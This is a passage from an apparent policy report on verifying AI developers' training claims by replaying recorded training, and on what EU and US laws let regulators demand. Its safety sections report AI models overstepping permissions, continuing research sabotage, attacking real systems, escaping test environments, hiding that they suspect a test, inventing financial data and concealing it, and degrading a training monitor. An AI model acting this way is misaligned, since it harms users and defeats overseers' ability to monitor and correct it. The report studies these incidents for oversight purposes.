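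With a data exclusion claim, however, the auditor may know exactly which texts to test. If a novelist suspects that a developer used her books, the auditor could measure the model's memorisation of those books at every checkpoint and look for a sudden rise. With a million tokens of text, 1,000 checkpoints and a model of 2 × 10^11 weights, this would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, far less than replaying 3% of a large run. A sudden rise would suggest which segment to replay. But training on a book only once may raise memorisation too little to detect, so finding no rise would be weak evidence that the developer left the book out.

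### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses*, from September 2026, describes a system that can detect added data as well as missing data. Software on the developer's machines records every update and replays a random sample of them, normally 1%, during training. The researchers built it to let scientists check each other's results, but a regulator could use it for the same purpose.

Before and after each update, the software records a compact fingerprint of the weights, called a sketch, and hashes of the optimizer state. It also records a hash of the batch. The sketch at the end of one update has to match the sketch at the start of the next, so a developer can't insert undeclared steps between two records. To make the sketch, the software multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns,

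r = θQ,

and hashes the result. This is fast enough to do at every step. A developer who wanted to alter the weights without affecting the sketch would need a change δ for which δQ = 0. If Q has l columns, such a change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches, so the developer can't get away with altering just one or two.

The software decides whether to replay an update only after recording its result, using a hash of the record so far. It replays an update by repeating the calculation with the declared batch and comparing the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals. Undeclared text should show up in the optimizer state. The developer can't keep restarting the run until the software happens to skip the updates that used undeclared text, because the verifier registers each attempt and rejects any that the developer abandons.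 The system also measures the size of the training program, since a developer could otherwise hide data in the code.

A verifier can then ask whether a particular text was in the training data. For every run of L consecutive tokens x_1, …, x_L, the software records the number

H = x_1 a^(L−1) + x_2 a^(L−2) + … + x_L (mod p),

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. The verifier calculates the same numbers for the text in question and looks for them in the record. A match shows that the developer used the passage. Finding no match shows that the developer didn't use it, provided the record is complete. *Training Witnesses* offers protection against false claims of exclusion only if the verifier has the training data as well as the model. The search also finds only exact copies, so changing one token in every L defeats it, as does translating the text. A regulator would need the data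 anyway to search for altered copies.

The researchers tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. They added, removed and swapped training sequences, spreading the changes evenly over the run. By replaying 1% of updates, the system detected nearly all attacks large enough to poison a model, judging by earlier research. In the same tests, Choi and colleagues' method couldn't reliably detect added data.

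When the researchers trained a model with 2.02 billion weights on two chips, recording and replay made each step take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same slowdown held for a run of 116,000 chip-days, it would add about 22,000 chip-days, compared with about 3,500 for replaying 3% of the run afterwards, not counting storage and the overhead of making the run deterministic. But the regulator needs hardly any computing power of its own, because a single processor core can check the finished record.

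Like any random replay, the system can miss undeclared data concentrated in a few updates, because it may not replay those updates. The mathematical guarantee is also weak against a developer who edits the weights directly without changing the optimizer state. If the edit doesn't affect the sketch, a replay detects it only when the one randomly chosen weight is among those altered. The researchers tried to find harmful edits of this kind for a model with 100 million weights, and the sketch detected every attempt they report. They haven't shown that this would hold for larger models.

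The developer also controls the machines that run the recording software. The researchers rely on a component called an attestor, which signs the records and checks that nobody has tampered with the rest of the software. They obfuscated its code to make it hard to analyse, and they assume that the developer can't copy, forge or modify it. To test this, they gave an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 eight hours to produce a convincing false record, but the agent failed. They did not carry out a full professional security audit.

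A frontier developer could put skilled engineers on the same task for months, so a regulator shouldn't rely on obfuscation alone. An accredited auditor could run the attestor on separate hardware, or the regulator could require a cryptographic proof that the recording software ran correctly. The researchers assume such a proof in their mathematical argument but use obfuscation in their working system because it is faster.

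### Material that arrives through another model

A developer can declare all its data, train exactly as recorded and still produce a model that has learned from excluded material. Suppose a company starts from an open model that another developer trained on pirated books. The company's own data contains none of the books, and every step replays correctly, because the books affected the weights before the company's record began. *Training Witnesses* makes no claim about the starting weights.

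Text written by another model causes the same problem. A model trained on the books can summarise their plots, and one trained on hazardous research can explain it in new words. If a developer trains on this output, its dataset may contain no excluded document, and the replay will match. A search by meaning might find some of the text, but only if the auditor knows what to look for.

If a claim covers earlier models, the auditor has to trace each of them back to its own training data. The European Commission's template for training data summaries makes this slightly easier. A company that modifies a model already on the EU market must name the original and link to its summary if there is one, and a developer that generates training text with a model on the market must name that model. But the company that modifies a model only has to describe the data it used for the modification, and the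 AI Accountability Lab estimated in August that about 20 models still lacked a summary.

If the earlier developer kept a full transcript, an auditor can search and replay that too. If not, the company can support only a narrower claim, such as "we did not add this material in our own training".

### Claims of retraining and unlearning

A developer that discovers it trained on material it should have excluded may try to repair the model instead of retraining it from scratch. It can add a filter that blocks certain answers, or use machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove the influence of particular texts. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither method cures the original legal violation.

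They assume, for the sake of argument, that unlearning works perfectly and the model answers every question exactly as if it had never seen the material. They argue that the developer is still liable, because copyright infringement is complete as soon as someone makes an unauthorised copy. A thief who returns stolen property may get a lighter punishment but has still committed theft. They add that collecting the data may also have broken a contract or a website's terms. The material may also have helped the developer reach the market sooner, and the developer keeps that advantage after deleting the material.

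They also argue that the weights can count as an unlawful copy, because someone with the right tools could extract the work from them. This is a reasonable argument against filters, which leave the weights unchanged. But it fits badly with the assumption of perfect unlearning, since nobody could extract a book by questioning a model that answers as if it had never seen the book.

The main objection is that training may not infringe copyright. Supporters compare it to Google's scanning of books for its search engine, which a US court held to be fair use. Utsunomiya and colleagues reply that Google's search results led readers to the books, while AI-generated text competes with the works the model was trained on. They add that developers can now buy licences for training data. To show that pirated sources weaken a fair use defence, they cite a June 2025 ruling in a case that authors brought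 against Anthropic. But the judge held that the training itself was fair use, and ruled against Anthropic only over the pirated copies it kept in its library. Whether unauthorised training is unlawful is therefore much less settled than their argument suggests.

Another objection is that paying to license billions of documents could bankrupt AI companies. Utsunomiya and colleagues answer that collective licensing can reduce the cost, and that copying doesn't become legal just because permission is hard to get.

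Their argument is more convincing on a narrower point that doesn't depend on copyright. Unlearning changes the model but not how it was trained, so a developer that has unlearned data still can't truthfully say "we did not train on this."

Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend that, instead of using unlearning, the developer go back to a checkpoint from before the material entered training and continue from there without it. An auditor can check this retraining by replay. The auditor confirms that the checkpoint appears in the original sealed record, searches the data used before the checkpoint and after training resumed for the excluded material, and does an ordinary replay audit of both the old and the new parts of the run.

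Going back to a checkpoint may not save much computing, because developers usually shuffle their data. If n articles from a newspaper are scattered at random through a training run, the first one appears on average after a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the run, and the developer has to repeat the rest. That is half the run on average for one article and 99% for 99 articles. A developer could repeat less of the run by training on disputed sources last. The method of Choi and colleagues allows a developer to train on several datasets in turn, each in its own random order.

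Replay can establish less about unlearning. Many unlearning methods train the model a little further to make it worse at reproducing the unwanted text. An auditor can replay these steps and confirm that the developer carried them out as described, but this doesn't show whether they worked. The auditor would also have to test the finished model, for example by trying to extract the text. Even failing to extract it wouldn't prove that all of its influence had gone.

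An order to delete data can also prevent later checks, because the auditor needs the original batches to replay the steps that used them. The hashes would remain, but nobody could recover the text from them. The GDPR lets companies keep data they need for legal claims, but it is unclear whether this exception would cover an audit transcript. A regulator could have an auditor replay the affected segments before the deletion. Afterwards, replaying a new model's training can show that it started from fresh weights, but it can't prove that the company destroyed every copy of the old model.

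## Checking that claimed safety training took place

Developers also make claims about how they train models to behave well, and some of the practices they describe leave no reliable sign in the finished model. For example, OpenAI's stated practice, as of September 2026, is not to show a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to automated graders during reinforcement learning. A grader is a program, often another language model, that scores the result.

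Withholding a model's reasoning from the grader during training is meant to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning text may contain information that training penalises in the answer itself, such as an intent to misbehave. A grader with access to the reasoning could mark the model down for admitting that it planned to cheat. The model might then stop cheating or just stop admitting it. An outsider who finds no such admissions in the finished model's reasoning can't tell which happened, or whether the model ever meant to cheat.

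### Errors that developers have disclosed

Anthropic described a similar practice in its April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. It said it does not train against the chain of thought, with two exceptions. Some training examples based on earlier models' output had passed through filters that had access to the reasoning. A technical error had also given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error occurred in office tasks, tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

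In August, Anthropic published estimates for several more models, which thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were closed, but then found more. OpenAI built a system to detect such errors, scanned its past training runs, and also found that some graders had received the chain of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, read a draft of OpenAI's account and gives the figure for one model in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

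| Model | Share of episodes in which grading had access to the chain of thought | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 0.2% | thezvi |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 5.1% | thezvi |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | at least 1.4% | thezvi |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | at least 0.27% | thezvi |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% | thezvi |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Redwood Research |

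Anthropic's August estimates count only the episodes it later used for training, which may explain why the figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% it gave in April.

In these cases the developers seem to have believed that they were following their own practice. In an earlier case, Anthropic's staff did not agree on what the practice was. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes the company as saying that there had been internal miscommunication on the topic, and that its training had probably discouraged some models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. A regulator checking such a claim will therefore mostly be looking for mistakes the developer doesn't know about.

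OpenAI investigated whether its error had done any harm. It found that graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and that a measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also re-ran the training and found that the measure had not changed. This rerun is the closest example of a replay in these disclosures. However, OpenAI used it to compare two outcomes, whereas an auditor would compare the rerun with the training record.

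Redwood Research found this evidence reassuring but incomplete. Its reviewer imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or about 15 episodes in a million, and a grader that lowers the score only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without changing the overall measure. The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed such mentions at around 3%. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the leak did substantially damage its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning.

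### Replaying supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, one of the two methods of post-training, the developer trains the model on example conversations. The software turns each conversation into a sequence of tokens x_1, x_2, and so on. Training works as in pre-training, except that the loss counts only the tokens that the model should learn to produce:

L = −Σ m_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) / Σ m_t.

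Here p is the probability the model assigns to a token given the earlier ones, and m_t is 1 for a token the model should learn and 0 for one that only provides context, such as a token in the user's question. To replay a step, the auditor needs everything in a pre-training transcript, plus the conversation format and the value of m_t for every token. The exact replays by Xia and colleagues were all of supervised fine-tuning runs, so the method works at least on a small scale.

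An error in the values of m_t can make training do the opposite of what was intended. While training the model that became Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used conversations in which the model had already misbehaved to teach it to report its own misbehaviour. A bug set m_t to 1 for all of the model's turns, so the model also learned to misbehave. According to Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, the model became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point to continue harmful text that testers had written as if the model had said it. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the faulty dataset was used.

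A replay of the faulty steps would have matched the record exactly, because the software followed the instructions in the dataset. An auditor could have found the bug only by reading the weights assigned to the tokens and comparing them with the developer's description of the dataset.

### Replaying reinforcement learning

Suppose that, in a reinforcement learning step, the developer gives the model a request for help with making a poison. The model writes four answers, two of which refuse. A grader gives each refusal a score of 1 and each of the others 0. The software subtracts the average score, 0.5, which leaves an advantage A_i of +0.5 for the refusals and −0.5 for the rest. It then moves the weights in the direction

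Σ A_i ∇ ln p(y_i | x),

where x is the request, y_i an answer and ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights. This makes the refusals more likely and the other answers less likely. Practical systems add limits on how far the weights can move in one step.

Two features of large systems complicate the record. In many tasks, the model calls tools, such as a web search, and reads the response before it continues. Training may also be asynchronous, with some chips generating answers while others update the weights, so an answer may come from weights that are several steps old. The update then has to correct for the difference between old and new weights.

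| What the developer must record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every sampled answer and its random seed | The answers are the training data for the step, and exist nowhere else |
| The version of the weights behind each answer | In asynchronous training, it may not be the latest one |
| Tool responses | A website may return something different today |
| The exact input to the grader | It shows whether the grader received the chain of thought |
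| The version and settings of the grader or reward model | Developers retrain these, and a new version gives different scores |
| Human ratings | Nobody can recompute a person's judgement |
| The order in which answers entered the updates | It can depend on which chips finished first |

With this record, an auditor can recompute an update from the answers and scores. A match proves that those answers and scores produced the recorded change in the weights, but not that the model wrote the answers or that the grader gave the scores. A developer could have written the answers by hand and invented the scores, and the recomputed update would still match.

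To check the scores, the auditor runs the recorded grader on the recorded input. A match with the logged score shows that this grader gives this score to this text. Human ratings have to come from the log, so the auditor could at most ask other people to rate the same answers and see whether their ratings broadly agree with the logged ones.

Regenerating the answers is harder. The auditor loads the right version of the weights, sets the recorded seed, and has the model regenerate the answer, with tool responses taken from the log. A match proves that the model produced the answer under the recorded conditions. If the auditor supplied the seeds, it also proves that the developer didn't generate many answers and keep only the ones that suited it. But generation has to be exactly repeatable, because a single different token can change everything after it.

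If exact repetition isn't possible, the auditor can pass the recorded answer through the recorded weights and look at the probability of each token. Text from another source will usually contain tokens that this model would almost never have chosen. This check can't detect whether an answer was selected from a hundred, since all hundred would pass.

Some technical proposals do not yet cover reinforcement learning. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose checking training with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents. Their design covers only pre-training of dense models, and they list reinforcement learning among the open problems. They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years.

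### Checking what the grader received

To check the claim about graders, an auditor mostly needs the logs. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error, and that noticing it should have taken a few hours. If 8% of inputs contain the chain of thought, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them 99.98% of the time.

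Rarer errors take far larger samples to find. An earlier error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes. An auditor would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it with 100 draws, and would have needed about 30,000 for a 95% chance. According to Webull, Anthropic now aims to keep leaks below 0.1% of episodes, and catching a leak at exactly that rate would take about 3,000 draws. A program can search that many inputs for reasoning text. The auditor can also improve the sample by taking a few inputs from every set of tasks. Reward code tends to differ between sets, so this would find an error that affects all of one set, however small that set's share of the run.

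Redwood Research also suggests testing the reward code directly. The auditor takes a recorded episode, changes only the chain of thought, and scores it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning has reached the grader by some route. The auditor needs to re-execute only the grading, not the training.

A dishonest developer could give the grader the reasoning and then delete it from the logged inputs. Recomputing the weight updates wouldn't reveal this, because the log contains the scores the grader actually gave. Scoring the logged inputs again might reveal it, but only if the missing reasoning had changed some of the scores. If it had changed one score in a hundred, an auditor with an exactly repeatable grader would have to re-score about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of finding a mismatch.

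### Giving a short phase enough of the sample

Safety training is often a small part of a run, so a sample drawn evenly from the whole run will mostly miss it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^11 weights for 1,000,000 steps:

- 980,000 steps of pre-training
- 15,000 steps of general post-training
- 2,000 steps of safety training
- 3,000 further steps on programming tasks

The developer skipped 200 of the 2,000 safety steps and falsified the records to show that they had taken place. An auditor who replays 300 steps chosen at random from the whole training run has only a 5.8% chance of picking at least one of the skipped steps.

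If the auditor takes 60 of its 300 draws from the safety training, the chance of detection there rises to 99.8%. For a fabrication that covers 1% of the other steps, the chance falls only from 95% to 91%. Xia and colleagues found that skipped updates seldom stand out in a run's statistics, so the auditor has to set what share of the draws to take from each phase.

Short phases also take less storage to record thoroughly. One checkpoint of this model takes up 2.4 to 2.8 terabytes, so saving one at each of the 2,000 safety steps would take about 5 petabytes, compared with roughly 2,500 petabytes for the whole run. The auditor could even replay the entire phase. If each safety step used 8,192 answers of 8,000 tokens, generating the answers and training on them would take about 10^20 FLOP per step. All 2,000 steps would take 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2% of the run's compute. The replay's share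 of chip time would be higher, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train.

This works if safety training is a separate phase. Many developers probably mix safety tasks with others in the same batches, and the auditor would then have to sample steps that contain safety tasks.

The chain of checkpoints must also continue to the released weights, which the auditor matches by hash as in a provenance audit. The 3,000 programming steps that follow the safety training change the same weights and could weaken what the model learned from it, even if nobody intended that. Reuel and colleagues list making models resistant to modification as an open problem, so a regulator can't assume that safety training will survive whatever follows it.

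If 100 of the 3,000 later steps contained undeclared training that weakened the model's refusals, the auditor would need to replay nearly 90 randomly chosen steps from that phase to have a 95% chance of finding one. Putting the same harmful requests to checkpoints from before, during and after the phase would take less work. If refusals fell suddenly between two checkpoints, the auditor would know to replay the steps between them.

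### Training carried out and safety achieved

A model could still be dangerous even if an auditor replayed every step of its safety training and found a perfect match. A reward defines which behaviour scores well during training, and several different motives can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. A replay of that training would have confirmed every reward and update, even though the program had not learned to seek the coin.

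Recent models have behaved badly despite extensive safety training. After early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions or destroying things to get round an obstacle. The released model still occasionally did some of this. Anthropic attributes the behaviour mainly to the model generalising wrongly from its training, and says it wouldn't expect to see direct evidence of this in the training. If so, an auditor with the complete training transcript would have found nothing wrong.

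Testers also gave Mythos Preview work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, an earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. Both did worse than the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which continued it in 3% of cases. The result also depended on which checkpoint the testers used.

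During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems on the internet. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the model was trying to solve its assigned exercise throughout.

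OpenAI published six reports of its own in September. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. These cases are weaker evidence because they occurred during training or evaluation, and some of the models may not have finished their safety training.

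Anthropic has better access to its own training records than any auditor would, yet it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in 2026 from very low to low. In September, it explained that the incidents in its cybersecurity exercises had made it less certain.

### Whether tests, code review and logs are enough

There is a good case that a regulator doesn't need replay to check safety training. The model's behavior is what matters to the public, and testers can measure it without training records. They can even partly test the effect of showing a model's reasoning to graders. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning at the present scale doesn't appear to make models' reasoning much less revealing. OpenAI has also released data and code from these tests, so outsiders can run many of them on other models.

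Tests become less reliable when models recognise them, and OpenAI says this has already affected the results of alignment tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. This gives a regulator more reason to ask how the developer trained the model, though replay wouldn't reveal how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

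Code review can find mistakes that affect a whole run. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, Redwood Research and METR each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA, in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that would have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. The review covered OpenAI's monitoring system, but reviewers could read reward code in the same way. They would still need a hash in the training record to know that the code they read was the code that ran.

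Logs are probably the best source for checking claims about post-training, and developers already keep many of them. Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. When the company ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. Automated log reading works well against ordinary problems. Anthropic tested its training monitor on known ways of scoring well without doing the task, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count them as severe. But after Mythos Preview repeatedly rewrote the transcripts with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the methods the monitor had reliably caught fell below that level.

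Logs also help only if someone reviews them. The office of US Rep. Casar notes in a letter to Anthropic that the first of the company's cybersecurity incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

A regulator would learn more about honest mistakes from sampled logs and a review of the reward code than from replay. All the grader errors in the table were honest mistakes, and OpenAI found its own by scanning past runs. Replay becomes useful when a developer might have invented the log. An auditor who recomputes some of the updates can confirm that the logged answers and scores produced the model's weights, which can't be established by reading the log. In the example above, replaying 60 safety steps would take about 180 H100 chip-days at 40% utilisation, plus extra time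 for generating text.

Some safety claims involve no computation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development. To check that such a review took place, a regulator would have to read the minutes and question the people who attended.

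## What current laws let regulators demand

As of November 2026, the European Commission can demand access to a model and documents about its training, while American states mostly receive safety reports. None of the laws below requires a developer to keep a training transcript or expressly lets an outsider replay one.

| Law | Records of training the developer must keep | Who can see them | Can an outsider re-run training? | Penalty for a false statement |
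|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Written documentation of methods, data and compute | The Commission and experts it appoints | Not stated, and open to argument | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | None that would allow a replay | An independent auditor; the state can obtain the audit report | Left to auditing standards | Civil penalties |
| California SB 53 | None that would allow a replay | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
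| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None; auditors keep their own files for ten years | An auditor the developer hires | Only if the developer agrees | For auditors, removal from the state registry |
| New York RAISE Act | None that would allow a replay | The state receives safety disclosures | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | None | An external auditor the company chooses | Not stated | None |

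### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must at least describe the design of the model and its training process, where the data came from and how the developer filtered them, the number of operations, the training time and the energy used. The developer can put all of this in a report written after training ends. The annex doesn't mention checkpoints, random seeds or the order of the data, so a developer could comply fully without giving an auditor what they need to re-execute any of the training.

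*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That is broad enough to cover training logs, reward code and hashes of checkpoints, if the developer has them. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software send requests to a model.

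*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details, and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each request for access must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. Access may include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is answering. It may extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' activity. In a replay on the developer's premises, this would help hide which segments the auditor was examining.

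Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Because giving a misleading answer is itself an offence, the Commission could fine a developer for a false training claim made in reply to a formal request, even if the developer had no duty to make the claim.

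Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first formal requests later that month, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments, including how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the commissioner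 responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the Commission has asked for checkpoints or a re-run. Virkkunen said that information requests are the usual first step and that formal investigations may follow.

### Whether Article 92 reaches checkpoints and a re-run

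Under the Act, an evaluation can be used to assess whether a developer has met its obligations, which include documenting training compute accurately. An evaluation limited to the finished model couldn't check the compute figure, so it couldn't serve that purpose. This supports a broad reading of the evaluation power, because EU courts often prefer the interpretation that makes a power effective.

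The implementing regulation also supports this reading. It introduces its list of types of access with "may include", so the list is not exhaustive, and it requires the developer to give access to every element of the model needed for the evaluation. Employees who train models work with checkpoints and training code every day, so employee-level access covers both. A checkpoint also contains weights for the same model from an earlier date.

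The opposing argument is that Article 92 grants access to a model, and training happened before the model existed in its present form. Apart from source code and weights, the items listed in the regulation concern a running model, such as its hosting infrastructure and its state during an interaction. The regulation doesn't mention training data, optimizer state or the training cluster. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the Act, so the Commission can't use one to add these things if Article 92 doesn't cover them.

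It is also unclear whether a developer that has to open its systems must spend thousands of chip-days repeating its work. The Commission could answer that it may already set minimum speeds for the access it requests, so developers have to supply some computing for evaluations. But answering test questions takes far less computing than replaying 1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would need about 2,900 H100 chip-days at 40% utilisation. The regulation requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and a developer could argue that billing records would settle a compute claim at a small fraction of the cost.

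The Commission could probably obtain the training code and any surviving checkpoints of a model it was evaluating. It could reasonably argue for replaying segments of the training run on its own computers, using data it had requested under Article 91. Ordering the developer to do the re-run would be much harder to defend. No court has ruled on any of this. The technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) told the Commission in April that the draft regulation needed significant improvements, so companies would probably contest a demanding interpretation.

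Winning that argument wouldn't help if the developer had already deleted the checkpoints. The Commission can fine a company for withholding files it has, but it can't easily fine one for deleting checkpoints, because the Act doesn't require developers to keep them.

A developer could also agree to a replay. If a developer offers commitments during talks about reducing a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make them binding. A company under investigation might offer to keep a transcript of its next training run and accept sampled replays. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if the company breaks such a commitment.

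### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine a developer's model risks and safeguards every year, following "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. According to Mondaq, it must also give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general if they ask.

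There is no generally accepted standard for auditing AI training yet, so what auditors examine will depend largely on what they agree with developers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. An auditor in Illinois might well comply with the law there without opening a training log.

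California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention duty covers safety documents but not the training run.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that violations, including materially false statements about compliance, carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The statute covers false statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the developer follows its own framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore be liable under this law for lying about safety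 training promised in its framework, but not for lying about training on pirated novels.

SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the auditors. From 2029, only firms registered with the state may audit an AI system's internal controls for compliance with California law. According to Mondaq, these firms must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limits. SB 813 also creates a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers, called independent verification organisations. Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September requires the state to publish the criteria for this tier by May 2027.

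A firm that replayed part of a run to confirm that a model stayed below California's 10^26 FLOP threshold would probably need to register. It would keep the replay results for ten years, and it should state in its report that the audit couldn't detect undeclared runs. Neither law requires a developer to hire such a firm, but developers have an incentive to do so because a court hearing a claim for harm caused by a model may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive.

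New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives oversight to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general can seek penalties for missing reports and false statements. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, and to keep those records until five years after the model was withdrawn. Amendments have since brought the Act closer to California's law. The original requirement covered tests of a model, not its training, but it shows that American legislators have been willing to require replicable testing in an AI law.

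### Ordinary consumer law

A state can also act against false training claims without an AI statute. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations.

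California's subpoena to OpenAI shows the limits of this approach. Attorney General Rob Bonta served it in September. His complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, says OpenAI answered with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested that allegation, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case continues, the state can ask the judge to order more disclosure, which might include training records. But a subpoena covers only documents that exist, and by the time a regulator suspects a false claim, the developer may have deleted its checkpoints in the normal course of business.

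### Washington

The federal government has a voluntary agreement and a bill. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. National Law Review notes that the accord names no supervising agency, sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' reports.

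Under the accord, an external auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's monitoring works. That assessment could include comparing samples of a training run with the logs, if the company agreed. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time.

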